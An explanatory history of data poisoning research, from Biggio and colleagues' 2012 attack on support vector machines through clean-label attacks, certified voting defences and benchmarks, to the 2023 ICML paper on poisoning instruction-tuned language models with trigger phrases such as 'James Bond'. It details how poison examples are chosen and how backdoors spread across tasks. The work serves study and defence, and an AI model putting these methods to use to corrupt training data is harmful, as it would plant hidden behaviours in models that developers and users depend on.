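# Data poisoning research at ICML, from support vector machines (2012) to instruction tuning (2023)

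## How can one training example mislead a classifier?

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained machine-learning model behaves as the attacker wants. Research on it grew out of computer security, where spam filters and intrusion detectors retrain on data that attackers help produce, and has since spread to image recognition and language models. In 2012, an early paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main venues, described an attack on support vector machines, a type of classifier then in wide use. A 2023 ICML paper described an attack on language models trained to follow written instructions.

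A classifier assigns each input to a class, such as spam or legitimate mail. Developers fit it to training data, a collection of labeled examples. They check and adjust it on a second collection, the validation data, and set aside a third, the test data, to estimate how often it will err on new inputs. The estimate is reliable only if future inputs follow the same distribution as the training set, an assumption that *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) calls stationarity. Someone who can write part of the training set can break that assumption on purpose.

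Attackers poison training data for different purposes. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, illustrates the main categories with a classifier of road signs. Indiscriminate poisoning, which includes the 2012 attack, raises the model's error on ordinary inputs, so that it misreads stop signs as speed limits. Targeted poisoning changes the output only on chosen inputs, such as one particular stop sign. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, so the model reads stop signs correctly unless they carry the attacker's mark. A backdoor attacker therefore needs access to the training data and later to the input.

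### Poisoning before 2012

Barreno and colleagues trace the theory of data poisoning, which predates the attacks, to Kearns and Li, who proved that a learner can in general keep its error below ε only if the attacker controls less than ε/(1+ε) of the training points. For a guaranteed error below 5%, the attacker must control less than about 4.8% of the points.

Barreno and colleagues distinguished causative attacks, which influence training, from exploratory attacks, which only probe a finished model. They analysed a simple anomaly detector that treats everything within a fixed radius of the training mean as normal and retrains on whatever it has accepted. An attacker who keeps placing points just inside the edge gradually moves the centre towards an intrusion that the detector used to reject. If the detector starts with N legitimate points, moving its centre by D radii takes at least N(e^D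 − 1) attack points. For N = 100, that means 172 points for one radius and 639 for two. These figures are lower bounds because the analysis assumes the attacker controls every point after the initial N, and an attack on a real system that also receives new legitimate traffic would take more.

Two years later, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues in the same Berkeley group attacked a deployed spam filter, SpamBayes, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it occurs in spam and in legitimate mail. The attack emails contained an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words. When the victim correctly marks these messages as spam, ordinary words acquire high spam scores. With 101 such messages in a training set of 10,000, the filter became too inaccurate to be useful to most users. The researchers pointed out that the 1% figure understates how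 much text the attacker added, since at 2% of messages, the attack emails held six to seven times as many words as the whole original collection. A second attack targeted one expected message, such as a competitor's bid, by guessing words it would contain. With good guesses, it kept that message out of the inbox 90% of the time.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) wrote in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* that earlier work had studied poisoning only for simple anomaly detectors, which undersold the SpamBayes work Nelson had led. A year earlier, in *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise* (2011), the three had examined manipulated labels in the training data of support vector machines and proposed a correction to make the classifier more robust. According to the University of Liechtenstein, where Laskov now works, the open question in 2011 was whether attacks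 on very simple learners would carry over to the more complex algorithms used in practice.

### Why a single point can matter

A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that separates two classes by drawing the boundary with the widest possible margin, which is the gap between the boundary and the nearest training points on either side. Only the training points at or inside that margin determine the boundary, so deleting all the others would not move it.

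Suppose two negative training examples lie on a line at −2 and −1, and two positive examples lie at 1 and 2. The boundary is at 0, halfway between the nearest opposing points, −1 and 1. If an attacker adds a point at 0.5 and labels it negative, the nearest opposing points become 0.5 and 1, and the boundary moves to 0.75. The classifier then mislabels genuine positive inputs between 0 and 0.75. Accuracy on the training data doesn't reveal the problem, because all five training points are on the side that matches their labels.

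An added point labelled negative at position p, between −1 and 1, puts the boundary at (p + 1)/2, so moving the point by 0.1 moves the boundary by 0.05. A point to the left of −1 has no effect, because another negative example is closer to the positives. If the point is at 1 or beyond, no boundary can separate the two classes.

That last difficulty is common in real data, so SVMs in practice use a soft margin, which permits violations but penalizes them. The penalty is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), where y is the label (+1 or −1) and f(x) is the classifier's score. It is zero for a point on the correct side and outside the margin, and otherwise grows in proportion to how far the point is past the margin's edge. A constant C sets how heavily violations count and caps the weight of any one training point. With C = 1, the same misplaced point at 0.5 moves the boundary to 0.5 instead of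 0.75, so the cap reduces the damage but does not prevent it.

### Finding the worst point

On a line one can find the most harmful position by trying them all. An image with hundreds of pixels allows no such search. Biggio and colleagues posed the task as an optimisation problem with two levels, one inside the other. The attacker fixes a label yₐ and looks for the point xₐ that solves

maximise over xₐ:  L(xₐ) = Σₖ max(0, 1 − yₖ·f(xₖ)),

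where the sum runs over a validation set that the attacker has drawn, and f is the SVM that results from training on the original data plus the attack point. The outer level pushes the loss up; the inner level, ordinary training, pushes the loss on its own data down. The hinge loss stands in for the number of mistakes, which changes only in jumps and so offers no slope to follow. (In their history of the field, Cinà and colleagues credit the first explicit two-level formulation to a different 2012 paper, on choosing which labels to flip.)

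Since L has many local peaks, the researchers climbed it by gradient ascent: work out which direction of movement raises the loss fastest, take a step, repeat. The trouble is that L depends on xₐ through a whole training run. Their solution uses the structure of a trained SVM, whose score has the form

f(x) = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢK(xᵢ, x) + b.

Here K is the kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two points, and b is an offset. The weight of training point i is αᵢ, which is between 0 and C. Points with weight zero are called reserve points and do not affect the classifier's output. Points with a weight strictly between 0 and C lie exactly on the margin. Points with weight C lie inside the margin or on the wrong side of the boundary.

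At the optimum two kinds of equality hold. Every point on the margin satisfies yᵢ·f(xᵢ) = 1, and the weights balance across the classes, Σᵢ αᵢyᵢ = 0. If the attack point moves by a tiny amount and no training point changes group, both equalities must still hold after retraining. The solution then changes smoothly, as the boundary at (p + 1)/2 did on the line. Differentiating the equalities gives a set of linear equations for the response of the weights and the offset:

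Qₛₛ·∂α + yₛ·∂b = −αₐ·∂Qₛₐ  and  yₛᵀ·∂α = 0.

The matrix Q holds the kernel values multiplied by the labels of the two points, s stands for the points on the margin and a for the attack point. One matrix inversion, over the margin points only, thus predicts how the SVM would respond to a small move, and no retraining is necessary to find the direction. Substituting the answer into the validation loss yields the gradient:

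∂L = −αₐ Σₖ (Mₖ·∂Qₛₐ + ∂Qₖₐ).

The sum covers the validation points that currently incur a loss. The first term is the attack point's indirect effect on the score of validation point k, through the other weights and the offset. Its factor Mₖ is calculated from the linear equations. The second term is the attack point's direct effect on that score. The equation printed in the paper omits the leading minus sign that the definition of L requires.

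If the attack point becomes a reserve point, its weight αₐ is zero. Because αₐ is a factor in the gradient, the gradient vanishes and the search stalls, just as a negative point to the left of −1 had no influence on the line. The attacker therefore starts from a copy of a genuine example with its label flipped to the other class, which usually places it far on the wrong side of the boundary for its new label.

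From there, each round of the attack computes the gradient, moves the point a small fixed distance along it and retrains the SVM. The steps have to be small because the derivation holds only while the groups keep the same members, and finding the longest safe step in a given direction is hard. Gradient methods commonly search for a good step length, but the researchers judged that recomputing the SVM after large moves would take too much computation. They retrained with an incremental method that updates the previous solution. The attack stops when a round raises the loss by no more than a set threshold.

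Kernels let an SVM draw curved boundaries by, in effect, mapping its inputs into another space, often of very high dimension, and separating them there with a flat surface. Earlier methods for nonlinear classifiers constructed attack points in that other space, where an attacker cannot place anything. In the gradient above, the attack point's movement enters only through derivatives of Q, which are derivatives of the kernel with respect to an ordinary input. For a linear kernel, the derivative with respect to xₐ is xᵢ. For the common radial (RBF) kernel, it is K(xᵢ, xₐ)·γ·(xᵢ − xₐ), where γ sets how quickly similarity falls off with distance. The attacker can therefore adjust actual pixels or measurements while the classifier works in the transformed space.

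With a radial kernel, similarity approaches zero with distance, so a remote point has little effect on the classifier's other scores. A linear kernel is a dot product, which can grow without limit as the point moves away, and the validation loss can grow with it. Without a constraint, the search would keep moving the attack point outward, and a simple outlier check would find it. Biggio and colleagues therefore limited how far the point could move from the training data.

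### The experiments

The first test used two overlapping classes of points in the plane, drawn from Gaussian distributions centred at −1.5 and 1.5 on the horizontal axis, with 25 training and 500 validation points per class. Because the data had only two dimensions, the researchers could check the search by brute force, training an SVM for every position of the attack point on a grid. With the linear kernel, the search ended at a corner of the permitted box. With the radial kernel, it stopped at a good local maximum of the hinge loss, which was also the position that caused the most classification errors in the region. The hinge loss was a fair substitute for the error rate in both cases.

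The second test used MNIST, a standard collection of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. Biggio and colleagues trained linear SVMs to distinguish 7 from 1, 9 from 8, and 4 from 0, with 100 training images and 500 validation images per problem. In the runs they displayed, a single attack image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attack changed the images in ways that people can interpret. The foot of a 7 labelled as a 1 straightened, the lower part of a 9 labelled as an 8 became rounder, and a 4 labelled as a 0 gained a ring of noise around its edge.

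Each search begins with a mislabelled copy of a real digit, so the error at the first step is the error caused by one random label flip. The optimisation then increases the error by a large amount. But random flipping is a weak baseline. Later work found that choosing which labels to flip at random is far from the best strategy, and Cinà and colleagues report that a simple heuristic can also do well against linear classifiers with less computation than gradient methods. The 2012 comparison shows that the position of the added point matters, but not whether this particular gradient is needed to find a good position.

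One poisoned image among 101 contaminates about 1% of the training set. At that level, Kearns and Li's limit rules out only guarantees of an error below roughly 1%. The SVM's error was far higher, so most of the damage was specific to this learner and this small training set, and a different learner might in principle have avoided it.

The 15–20% figure comes from runs the researchers presented as examples and is not an average. In a further experiment, they added more attack points one at a time and averaged the results over repeated random draws of the data. Error grew steadily with the share of poisoned points but varied widely between runs, which they attributed to the small training and validation sets. Error also tended to be higher on the validation set than on the test set. They attributed this to sample size too, but another likely cause is that the search had tuned the attack points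 to the validation images. The paper does not show how one point would affect an SVM trained on tens of thousands of images, and its MNIST tests did not cover nonlinear kernels.

### What the attacker has to know and control

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The one in the 2012 paper is generous to the attacker, who knows the learning algorithm, can draw fresh data from the same source and has the victim's exact training set. Biggio and colleagues called the last assumption generally unrealistic but defended it as a worst case, adding that a real attacker could use a surrogate set from the same distribution. That defence has held up reasonably well. Cinà and colleagues found that most poisoning attacks without full access to the victim rely on surrogates, and that the results often transfer.

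Control of the label is the more serious restriction. The attack is dirty-label, meaning its poison examples carry wrong labels, and the researchers conceded that it may fail where trusted people do the labelling. An attacker can send a message to a spam filter's users but cannot make them file it as legitimate. In some systems, though, wrong labels can still enter the training data. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) points to users who deliberately give wrong feedback, and to malware collections assembled from online services in which labelling errors are common. The earlier SpamBayes attack needed no false labels, so the restriction applies to this method and not to poisoning in general.

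The attacker must also turn the search result, a list of feature values, into a real object. For a digit, those values are the picture. For an email or a program, software first turns the object into features through steps that are hard to reverse, and a message with the required features may not exist. Biggio and colleagues left this problem open. They did explain how a poison example might reach a training set, because websites and decoy machines that gather malware for training also accept samples from attackers. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014), a later study that builds on the same attack, identifies the exposed systems as classifiers that learn continuously or retrain on data collected in use. The attacker has no way to add examples if a model is trained once on a closed, vetted dataset.

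### The 2022 award

ICML gave the paper its 2022 Test of Time award, which recognises work of lasting influence from the conference ten years earlier. According to AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced* (2022), Biggio explained in his award lecture that the three had wanted to attack something closer to the state of the art than the simple models of 2006 to 2010, and chose SVMs because they were popular and had a firm theoretical grounding. In *Talks*, a list on his website, Biggio calls the paper the first to propose gradient-based attacks against machine learning. He has been more critical of the realism of such work, and in *Wild Patterns*, a 2025 keynote on the field's first twenty years, he summed up its output as "toy problems with clear mathematical formulation".

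According to AIhub, the awards committee described the paper as one of the earliest and most influential on poisoning, and judged that it began the thorough investigation of the problem and inspired significant later research.

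## What did research between the two papers show about attacks and defences?

The 2012 attack depended on the structure of a trained SVM and required an attacker who could assign wrong labels. Later work removed both restrictions. By the time the paper won its award, most image recognition used deep neural networks. These networks pass an input through many layers of adjustable weights, called parameters, and unlike SVMs, they have no small set of margin points that determines the result.

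### Tracing a prediction to its training data

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, an ICML paper, generalised the gradient. Influence functions, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and 1980s, estimate how a fitted model would change if one training point counted slightly more or less. Training chooses the parameters θ that minimise the average loss, so at θ the average gradient is zero. If a training point z gains a little weight, θ must shift until the gradient is zero again. Differentiating that condition gives the effect on the loss at a test point t:

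influence(z, t) = −∇L(t, θ)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z, θ).

The two gradients describe how the losses at t and z change with the parameters. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and measures how strongly the data as a whole constrain the parameters. Deleting one of n points is the same as giving it an extra weight of −1/n, so the predicted change in test loss is −1/n times the influence. A point has a large influence if the model fits it badly, or if its gradient lies in a direction that the other data hardly constrain.

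The SVM attack also differentiated the conditions that hold at a trained optimum, and Koh and Liang call their own attack mathematically equivalent to it. They made the approach practical for larger models. Inverting H takes on the order of p³ operations for p parameters, which is impractical for a large network, so they approximated the product of H⁻¹ and a vector in steps that each take about as much computation as an ordinary gradient. For a digit classifier with 7,840 parameters, the predicted changes closely matched those from actual retraining. The theory assumes a loss with a single lowest point, which deep networks lack, but predicted and actual changes still had a correlation of 0.86 for a small network that had not finished training.

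They then attacked Inception, a pretrained image network, after adapting it to tell dogs from fish with 1,800 training images. The clean model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. They poisoned the training set separately for each of those 591 images. Altering a single training image flipped the prediction for 335 of them (57%), and altering ten flipped all but one.

These conditions favoured the attacker. Only the network's top layer was retrained, so the target was effectively a linear classifier on fixed features, and Koh and Liang expected larger training sets to be harder to attack. The alterations were also so small that each poisoned image rounds to the same 8-bit pixel values as the original. Saving it as an ordinary image file, which stores only the rounded values, would erase the poison.

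The formula also helps defenders. Koh and Liang flipped 10% of the labels in a set of 4,147 training emails, and found the errors sooner by checking the most influential emails first than by checking those with the highest loss. But Basu, You and Feizi (2019) showed in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* that the formula's estimate can be inaccurate when a whole group of points is removed from the training set.

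### Poison with correct labels

A deep image classifier converts each image into a list of numbers, its features, and its last layer separates the classes with flat boundaries in the space of those features. Two images that look different to a person can have almost the same features. Shafahi and colleagues used this in a 2018 paper at NeurIPS, another leading machine-learning conference. They took an image from the class they wanted the model to assign to a target image, and altered it slightly until its features nearly matched the target's. A human labeller still gives the altered image its correct label, and a model trained on it tends to put the target in the same class. This "feature collision" may fail on another network, because that network computes different features and the two images may be far apart in them.

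*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, ICML 2019) describes an attack in which the poisons' features surround the target's instead of matching them. The region that a linear classifier assigns to a class is convex, meaning that it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. If the target's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features, any linear classifier that gives all the poisons one label must therefore give the target that label. For example, if poisons labelled "ship" are at 1 and 3 on a line and the target, a frog, is at 2, any single threshold that puts both poisons on the ship side also puts the frog there.

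Since the attacker cannot see the victim's network, Zhu and colleagues trained substitute networks and minimised the target's distance from such an average in all of them at once:

minimise  Σᵢ ‖φᵢ(t) − Σⱼ cᵢⱼ·φᵢ(xⱼ)‖² / ‖φᵢ(t)‖².

Here φᵢ gives the features in substitute network i, t is the target image and xⱼ are the poisons. The weights cᵢⱼ are non-negative and add up to one within each network. They may differ between networks, so the target's features must lie among those of the poisons, but their exact position can vary. No pixel could change by more than a tenth of its range.

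The researchers tested the attack on networks pretrained on 48,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They then retrained each network's last layer on 500 images, including five poisoned images of ships. The attack aimed to make the network classify one particular image of a frog as a ship, and the researchers repeated the test for 50 frog images. The attack barely reduced accuracy on other images. It succeeded about half the time or more on most of the networks, while feature collision never reached 50%.

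When the victim retrained every layer, success fell to almost zero. Surrounding the target with poisons at several layers brought success back above 60% when the victim's architecture was among the attacker's substitutes, but the poisons rarely transferred to GoogLeNet, which has a rather different design. A successor, *Bullseye Polytope* (2020), centres the poisons on the target and raised success by about 50% on some victims.

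More people can carry out an attack that works with correct labels, because they do not need to control the labelling. Someone could post altered pictures online and wait for a company to collect them and pay people to label them accurately. Biggio and colleagues had conceded that using trusted labellers might defeat their attack, but it would not stop this one.

### Removing points that pull together

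At the learned parameters, the gradients of all the training points average out to zero. A small group of poisons can therefore hold the model away from where clean data would put it only if their gradients are large and point in roughly the same direction. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018), in *Sever*, which appeared at ICML in 2019, built a filter on this observation. Sever trains a model as usual, computes each point's gradient and subtracts the mean. It then finds the direction v in which the gradients vary most and scores point i by

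τᵢ = ((∇Lᵢ − mean gradient) · v)².

The defence removes the points with the highest scores, retrains, and repeats. If the clean gradients have a variance of at most σ² in every direction, and a fraction ε of the data is poisoned, the final model is close to a stationary point of the loss on clean data, with an error on the order of σ√ε. This bound does not depend on the number of features, whereas the error of most simple outlier filters grows with that number.

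Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on a spam filter, an SVM with 5,116 features and a 3% error on clean data. With 1% poison, the most damaging attack raised the error to 7.3% under Sever and to between 13.4% and 20.5% under the alternatives. With 3% poison, a few attacks raised the error under Sever to as much as 13.5%. The SVM had classified some of the poisoned points correctly, so they had zero loss and zero gradient, and Sever could detect them only after other poisoned points were removed. A third round of removal reduced the error to 7.4% or less. The researchers used the true share of poison to decide how many points to remove, but a real defender would have to guess that share.

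Sever protects the average loss. An attack on a single image of a frog hardly changes that average, so a defence against it needs a guarantee for individual predictions.

### Guarantees by voting

A certified defence is a training method with a proof that a given prediction will not change if the number of poison examples stays within a stated limit. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020; published at ICLR 2021) provides one by dividing the training data into disjoint parts, training a separate model on each and combining their predictions by vote. An example's own content, such as the sum of its pixel values, determines which part it goes to, so adding a new example does not move the others.

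Suppose 100 such models vote 70 to 30 for "frog" over "ship". An inserted example enters one part and can change at most one vote, which shrinks the lead by two. After 19 insertions the worst possible result is 51 to 49, and "frog" still wins. A twentieth could produce a tie, which a fixed rule would settle. Altering an existing example may move it to a different part, so each alteration counts as a deletion plus an insertion. "Frog" is therefore certain to win after up to nine alterations.

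The proof does not depend on what the poison looks like or how much the attacker knows. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), it also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger has no effect on models trained without poison.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, ICML 2022) tightened the guarantee. Its method splits the data into smaller pieces and gives each piece to several models, using more models so that each still sees the same share of the data. A poisoned example then reaches more models but the same proportion of the vote. Some of those models may already be voting for the wrong class, and poisoning them doesn't help the attack, so the proof can allow for more poison. The method requires more training.

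The larger cost is accuracy, because every model learns from a small fraction of the data. Wang and colleagues report these results for CIFAR-10, where a change is one insertion or deletion among 50,000 training images:

| Data per model | Method | Accuracy, no attack | Correct and certified, 10 changes | Correct and certified, 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/50 | Disjoint parts | 70.2% | 46.4% | 19.4% |
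| 1/50 | Overlapping parts | 70.4% | 50.3% | 19.9% |
| 1/250 | Disjoint parts | 55.8% | 44.3% | 34.0% |
| 1/250 | Overlapping parts | 55.9% | 46.5% | 37.6% |

Ten changes are 0.02% of the training set, and the method can certify only about half of the test images against them. Certified defences do better on easier tasks such as MNIST, where Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images against more than 500 insertions.

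In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), Wang, Levine and Feizi conjectured that if a task takes at least n clean examples to learn, a learner trained on N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. If they are right, voting with the most data-efficient learner is within a constant factor of the best possible defence, and better protection would have to come mainly from models that learn from fewer examples.

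### Attacks under common test conditions

As these defences developed, researchers were testing each new attack differently, often on a pair of classes that favoured the attack. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020, published at ICML in 2021), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues first reran four attacks on image classifiers under conditions close to the original ones, with success rates of 69% to 92%, and then changed one condition at a time.

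Common training methods, including random flips and crops of the images, cut the success rate of feature collision from 92% to 51% and that of Zhu and colleagues' attack from 88% to 19%. One backdoor attack's success rate dropped from 69% to 18% on a more widely used network. Feature collision succeeded only 7% of the time when the target photograph was mirrored, which suggests it would work poorly for an attacker who wants a real car or face misread from any angle. The share of poisoned data was also a poor measure of an attack's strength, because with the share fixed at 1%, success still varied with the size of the dataset, in no consistent direction.

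Schwarzschild and colleagues set up a common benchmark with random targets and barely visible changes to the poisoned images. With 25 of the 2,500 training images poisoned, Zhu and colleagues' attack succeeded 33% of the time when the attacker had the victim's feature extractor and 7% when the attacker did not. It succeeded 0.67% of the time against networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images.

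Two newer attacks did better. Witches' Brew, which Geiping and colleagues published at ICLR in 2021, reached a 26% success rate in that last test. Bullseye Polytope reached 44% against a network trained from scratch on TinyImageNet, a harder dataset, with 250 of its 100,000 images poisoned. The benchmark therefore gives more reason to doubt particular attacks and published success rates than to dismiss poisoning as a threat.

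In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that some inputs are much easier to poison than others, and that a defender can identify them using only a cleanly trained model. They recommend judging attacks by the hardest targets and giving extra protection to the easiest. Attackers may therefore do considerably better than the 2021 averages suggest if they can choose among several targets, or much worse if they need a specific one.

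### How much poison does it take to ruin a neural network?

A single poisoned image could badly damage the small SVMs of 2012, but the overall accuracy of neural networks trained on tens of thousands of images proved much harder to reduce. Lu, Kamath and Yu started from their own earlier method in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), presented at the same ICML as the attack on instruction-tuned models. Adding 3% poison with that method had reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard network, by only 5.5 points on CIFAR-10.

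They asked whether attacks were badly designed or faced a real barrier, and found some of each. Suppose the attacker wants training to end at a particular bad model w. Training can settle there only if the poison cancels the pull of the clean data:

g(clean) + ε·g(poison) = 0,

where g is the average gradient at w and ε is the number of poisons per clean example. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with a smooth loss, no poison point can contribute more than about 0.28 along the direction of w, however extreme it is. The attacker therefore needs

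ε ≥ (w · g(clean)) / 0.28.

If the clean data's pull is 0.14, no attack can work with fewer than one poisoned example for every two clean ones. Least-squares regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, has no such minimum, because a single point can pull arbitrarily hard.

For neural networks, meeting the threshold is necessary but may not be sufficient to produce the target model. One target model for ResNet-18 was 21.7 points less accurate than the clean model, and Lu and colleagues estimated that reaching it would take 1.29 poisons per clean example. They used the two-class formula because it predicted results better; the bound they proved for ten classes is about a quarter of that estimate. Smaller amounts of poison can still reduce accuracy. Their improved method, which searches directly for poisons that cancel the clean gradient, lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by 13.7 points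 with 3% poison, well over twice the drop from the earlier attack. With one poison per clean example, the drop grew only to 18.3 points.

The method assumes that the attacker knows the victim's architecture and clean training data. Some of its strength came from pixel values outside the normal range. On MNIST, keeping the poisons within that range cut the damage to a small network from 9.6 points to 5.9, and the Sever defence reduced it further to 4.4.

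Voting helped less than its guarantee might suggest. With 0.8% of the training data poisoned, the undefended MNIST network still scored 96.4%. The version with 1,200 voting models scored 95.5% before any attack, so in this case the defence reduced accuracy more than the poisoning did.

### Towards targets and triggers

A 14-point drop in accuracy is also easy to notice. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) observes that most accuracy-lowering attacks would fail if a customer buying a trained model checked it on validation data before using it. The same check does not reveal targeted attacks and backdoors, because they leave ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. Much of the field had turned to these attacks well before Lu and colleagues measured the barrier, partly because they are harder to detect and partly because early indiscriminate attacks on neural networks had produced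 weak results.

Much of the work on backdoors took place outside ICML. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a road-sign classifier that worked normally but read a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign carried a small sticker. Their attacker controlled the whole training process, as a contractor or the supplier of a pretrained model might. In the same year, Chen, Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker could plant a backdoor by controlling only the data. They used about 50 poison examples and no knowledge of the victim's model to attack a face-recognition system, and the backdoor worked more than 90% of the time. A trigger avoids the problem of the mirrored photograph because it can work on a whole class of inputs and the attacker decides when to present it.

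In early backdoor attacks, the poison examples contained the trigger, which left evidence in the data. Wallace, Zhao and colleagues removed that evidence for text in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, published in 2021 at NAACL, a conference on language processing. They added 50 examples to the training set of a model that classifies reviews as positive or negative, and afterwards it frequently classified texts that mentioned James Bond as positive. None of the 50 examples contained the name, so searching the training data for it would not have revealed them. To create the poison examples, the researchers approximated the two-level problem of 2012, choosing words so that a training step on the poison would push the model towards the wrong answer on texts with the trigger phrase. The defences they tried reduced the effect, but lowered accuracy somewhat or required extra human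 labelling. Wallace later co-wrote the 2023 ICML paper, which extended trigger phrases from a single task to many.

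## How did the 2023 paper poison instruction-tuned models, and have its findings held?

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of documents. Instruction tuning then trains it on many tasks written as instructions with example answers, which also enables it to follow instructions for new tasks. Developers want as many tasks as possible, and outsiders supply many of them. Google trained FLAN-PaLM on more than a thousand public datasets, and OpenAI trained InstructGPT partly on prompts that users typed into its website. Super-NaturalInstructions, an academic collection of tasks, accepts submissions from anyone.

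In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed how an attacker could poison the training data to control a model's answers whenever a chosen trigger phrase appears. Their new claim was that poison examples in some training tasks also change the model's answers on tasks that nobody poisoned. Instruction tuning is useful because models generalise from the training tasks to new ones, and the poison generalises in the same way.

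In the 2023 paper's threat model, the attacker can add between 50 and 500 examples to a much larger training set but cannot access the victim's weights. Dirty-label poison is suited to attacking a developer who takes in user data without checking it. Clean-label poison, which is correctly labelled like the poisoned images of 2018 and 2019, would still work if the developer wrote its own answers, so it also threatens a service that collects only prompts from its users.

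Getting the poisoned examples into a commercial model's training data may be the harder part. Wan and colleagues note that OpenAI trained InstructGPT on only a small fraction of the prompts it received. If a developer keeps one prompt in a hundred, an attacker would have to submit about 10,000 poisoned prompts to get 100 into the training data.

### Choosing the poison examples

Earlier attacks worked out how each poison example would affect the trained model, which takes too much computation for a model with billions of parameters and many training tasks. Wan and colleagues instead asked which examples would most affect a much simpler classifier that only counts words and short phrases. It gives each text a positive score

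s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …,

where xᵢ is the number of times phrase i occurs and wᵢ is its weight. The probability of a positive label is 1/(1 + e^(−s)). If the attacker labels a text positive, the gradient of the loss on the trigger's weight is

∂L/∂w_T = −x_T / (1 + e^s),

where x_T counts the trigger phrase. Training moves each weight against its gradient, so a large negative value gives the trigger a strong push towards positive. A text that mentions the trigger once and already scores as positive, with s = 2, gives −0.12. A text that mentions it three times and scores as negative, with s = −1, gives −2.19, about 18 times as much.

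The best poison therefore repeats the trigger, looks negative and carries a positive label. To find such texts, the researchers took existing datasets, replaced the names in them with the trigger phrase, and ranked every text by

φ = Norm(count of the trigger) − Norm(probability of a positive label).

Norm rescales each quantity to run from 0 to 1 across the collection. The probability comes from an instruction-tuned model that the attacker trains as a stand-in for the victim's.

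For a dirty-label attack, the attacker uses the ranking to select strongly negative texts and mislabels them. A clean-label attacker has to choose among positive texts that the stand-in model misclassifies as negative. Many of the top-ranked texts had wrong labels in the original datasets, so the researchers removed them by hand. The remaining texts were often only mildly positive.

### Making a name sound positive

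The first experiment used Tk-Instruct, an open instruction-tuned model, in sizes from 770 million to 11 billion parameters. Wan and colleagues trained it for ten epochs, or passes through the data, on ten datasets of about 500 examples each. Half the datasets concerned sentiment and half concerned toxic comments. The researchers spread the poison over five of the ten, so 100 poison examples made up about 2% of the training set. (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) argues that the number matters more than the share.)

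The researchers then inserted the trigger "James Bond" into negative examples from thirteen tasks outside the training set and counted how often the model labeled them positive (or harmless, in the toxicity tasks). With 100 dirty-label training examples, the 3-billion-parameter model did this 92.8% of the time. With clean-label examples, the rate was 55.6% for 100 and 77.6% for 400. Accuracy on ordinary inputs did not change. The attack also worked with other triggers, including "this talentless actor", which is itself negative.

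These results support the claim that the poisoning spreads to held-out tasks, though those tasks were fairly similar to the poisoned ones. All thirteen tasks involve judging whether a text is good or bad in some sense, and both the poisoned datasets and the held-out tasks included toxicity and insult detection in online comments.

The ranking method has weaker support. With 100 dirty-label examples, randomly chosen texts worked better than ranked ones on the held-out sentiment tasks (83.8% against 69.2%) but much worse on the toxicity tasks (37.7% against 70.7%). Ranking helped the poison spread to more kinds of task, but random selection was already a strong attack. Both figures for ranked texts are well below the 92.8% reported elsewhere for the same number of poisons, and the paper does not explain the gap.

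*Instructions as Backdoors* (2023) provides independent evidence that poisoning spreads across datasets. Its attack changed only the instructions, not the examples or their labels. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time on four language datasets, and the poisoned models showed the same behaviour on 15 other datasets without further training.

### Breaking unrelated tasks

In a second experiment, Wan and colleagues tried to make the model fail at any task when the trigger appeared. They used 756 training tasks and tested on 119 others from categories absent from training, such as title generation. The abstract in the ICML proceedings gives the number of held-out tasks as "hundreds". The poison examples taught the model to answer with the trigger phrase, whatever the instruction was.

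Across all settings, this reduced scores on inputs containing the trigger by 39.3 points on average, about twice the effect of using random words as answers. The poisoned models tended to produce degenerate answers, averaging two characters compared with 27 for an unpoisoned model, and seldom learned to repeat the phrase. Without the trigger, the poisoned model scored slightly higher than the unpoisoned one.

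The attack worked much better when more tasks were poisoned. The researchers divided 756 poison examples, more than the threat model allows, among different numbers of tasks. With two tasks, scores fell by 10.6 points. An unpoisoned model lost 8.1 because inserting a new name makes some of the reference answers wrong, so the poison hardly spread to other tasks. With 18 tasks, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 43.5 points between training runs, and with 36 it stayed between 42.9 and 46.0. A likely reason is that when only a few tasks are poisoned, the model can treat the behaviour as part of those tasks, whereas in a varied set the poison examples have only the trigger in common. Five poison examples per task were almost as effective as larger numbers.

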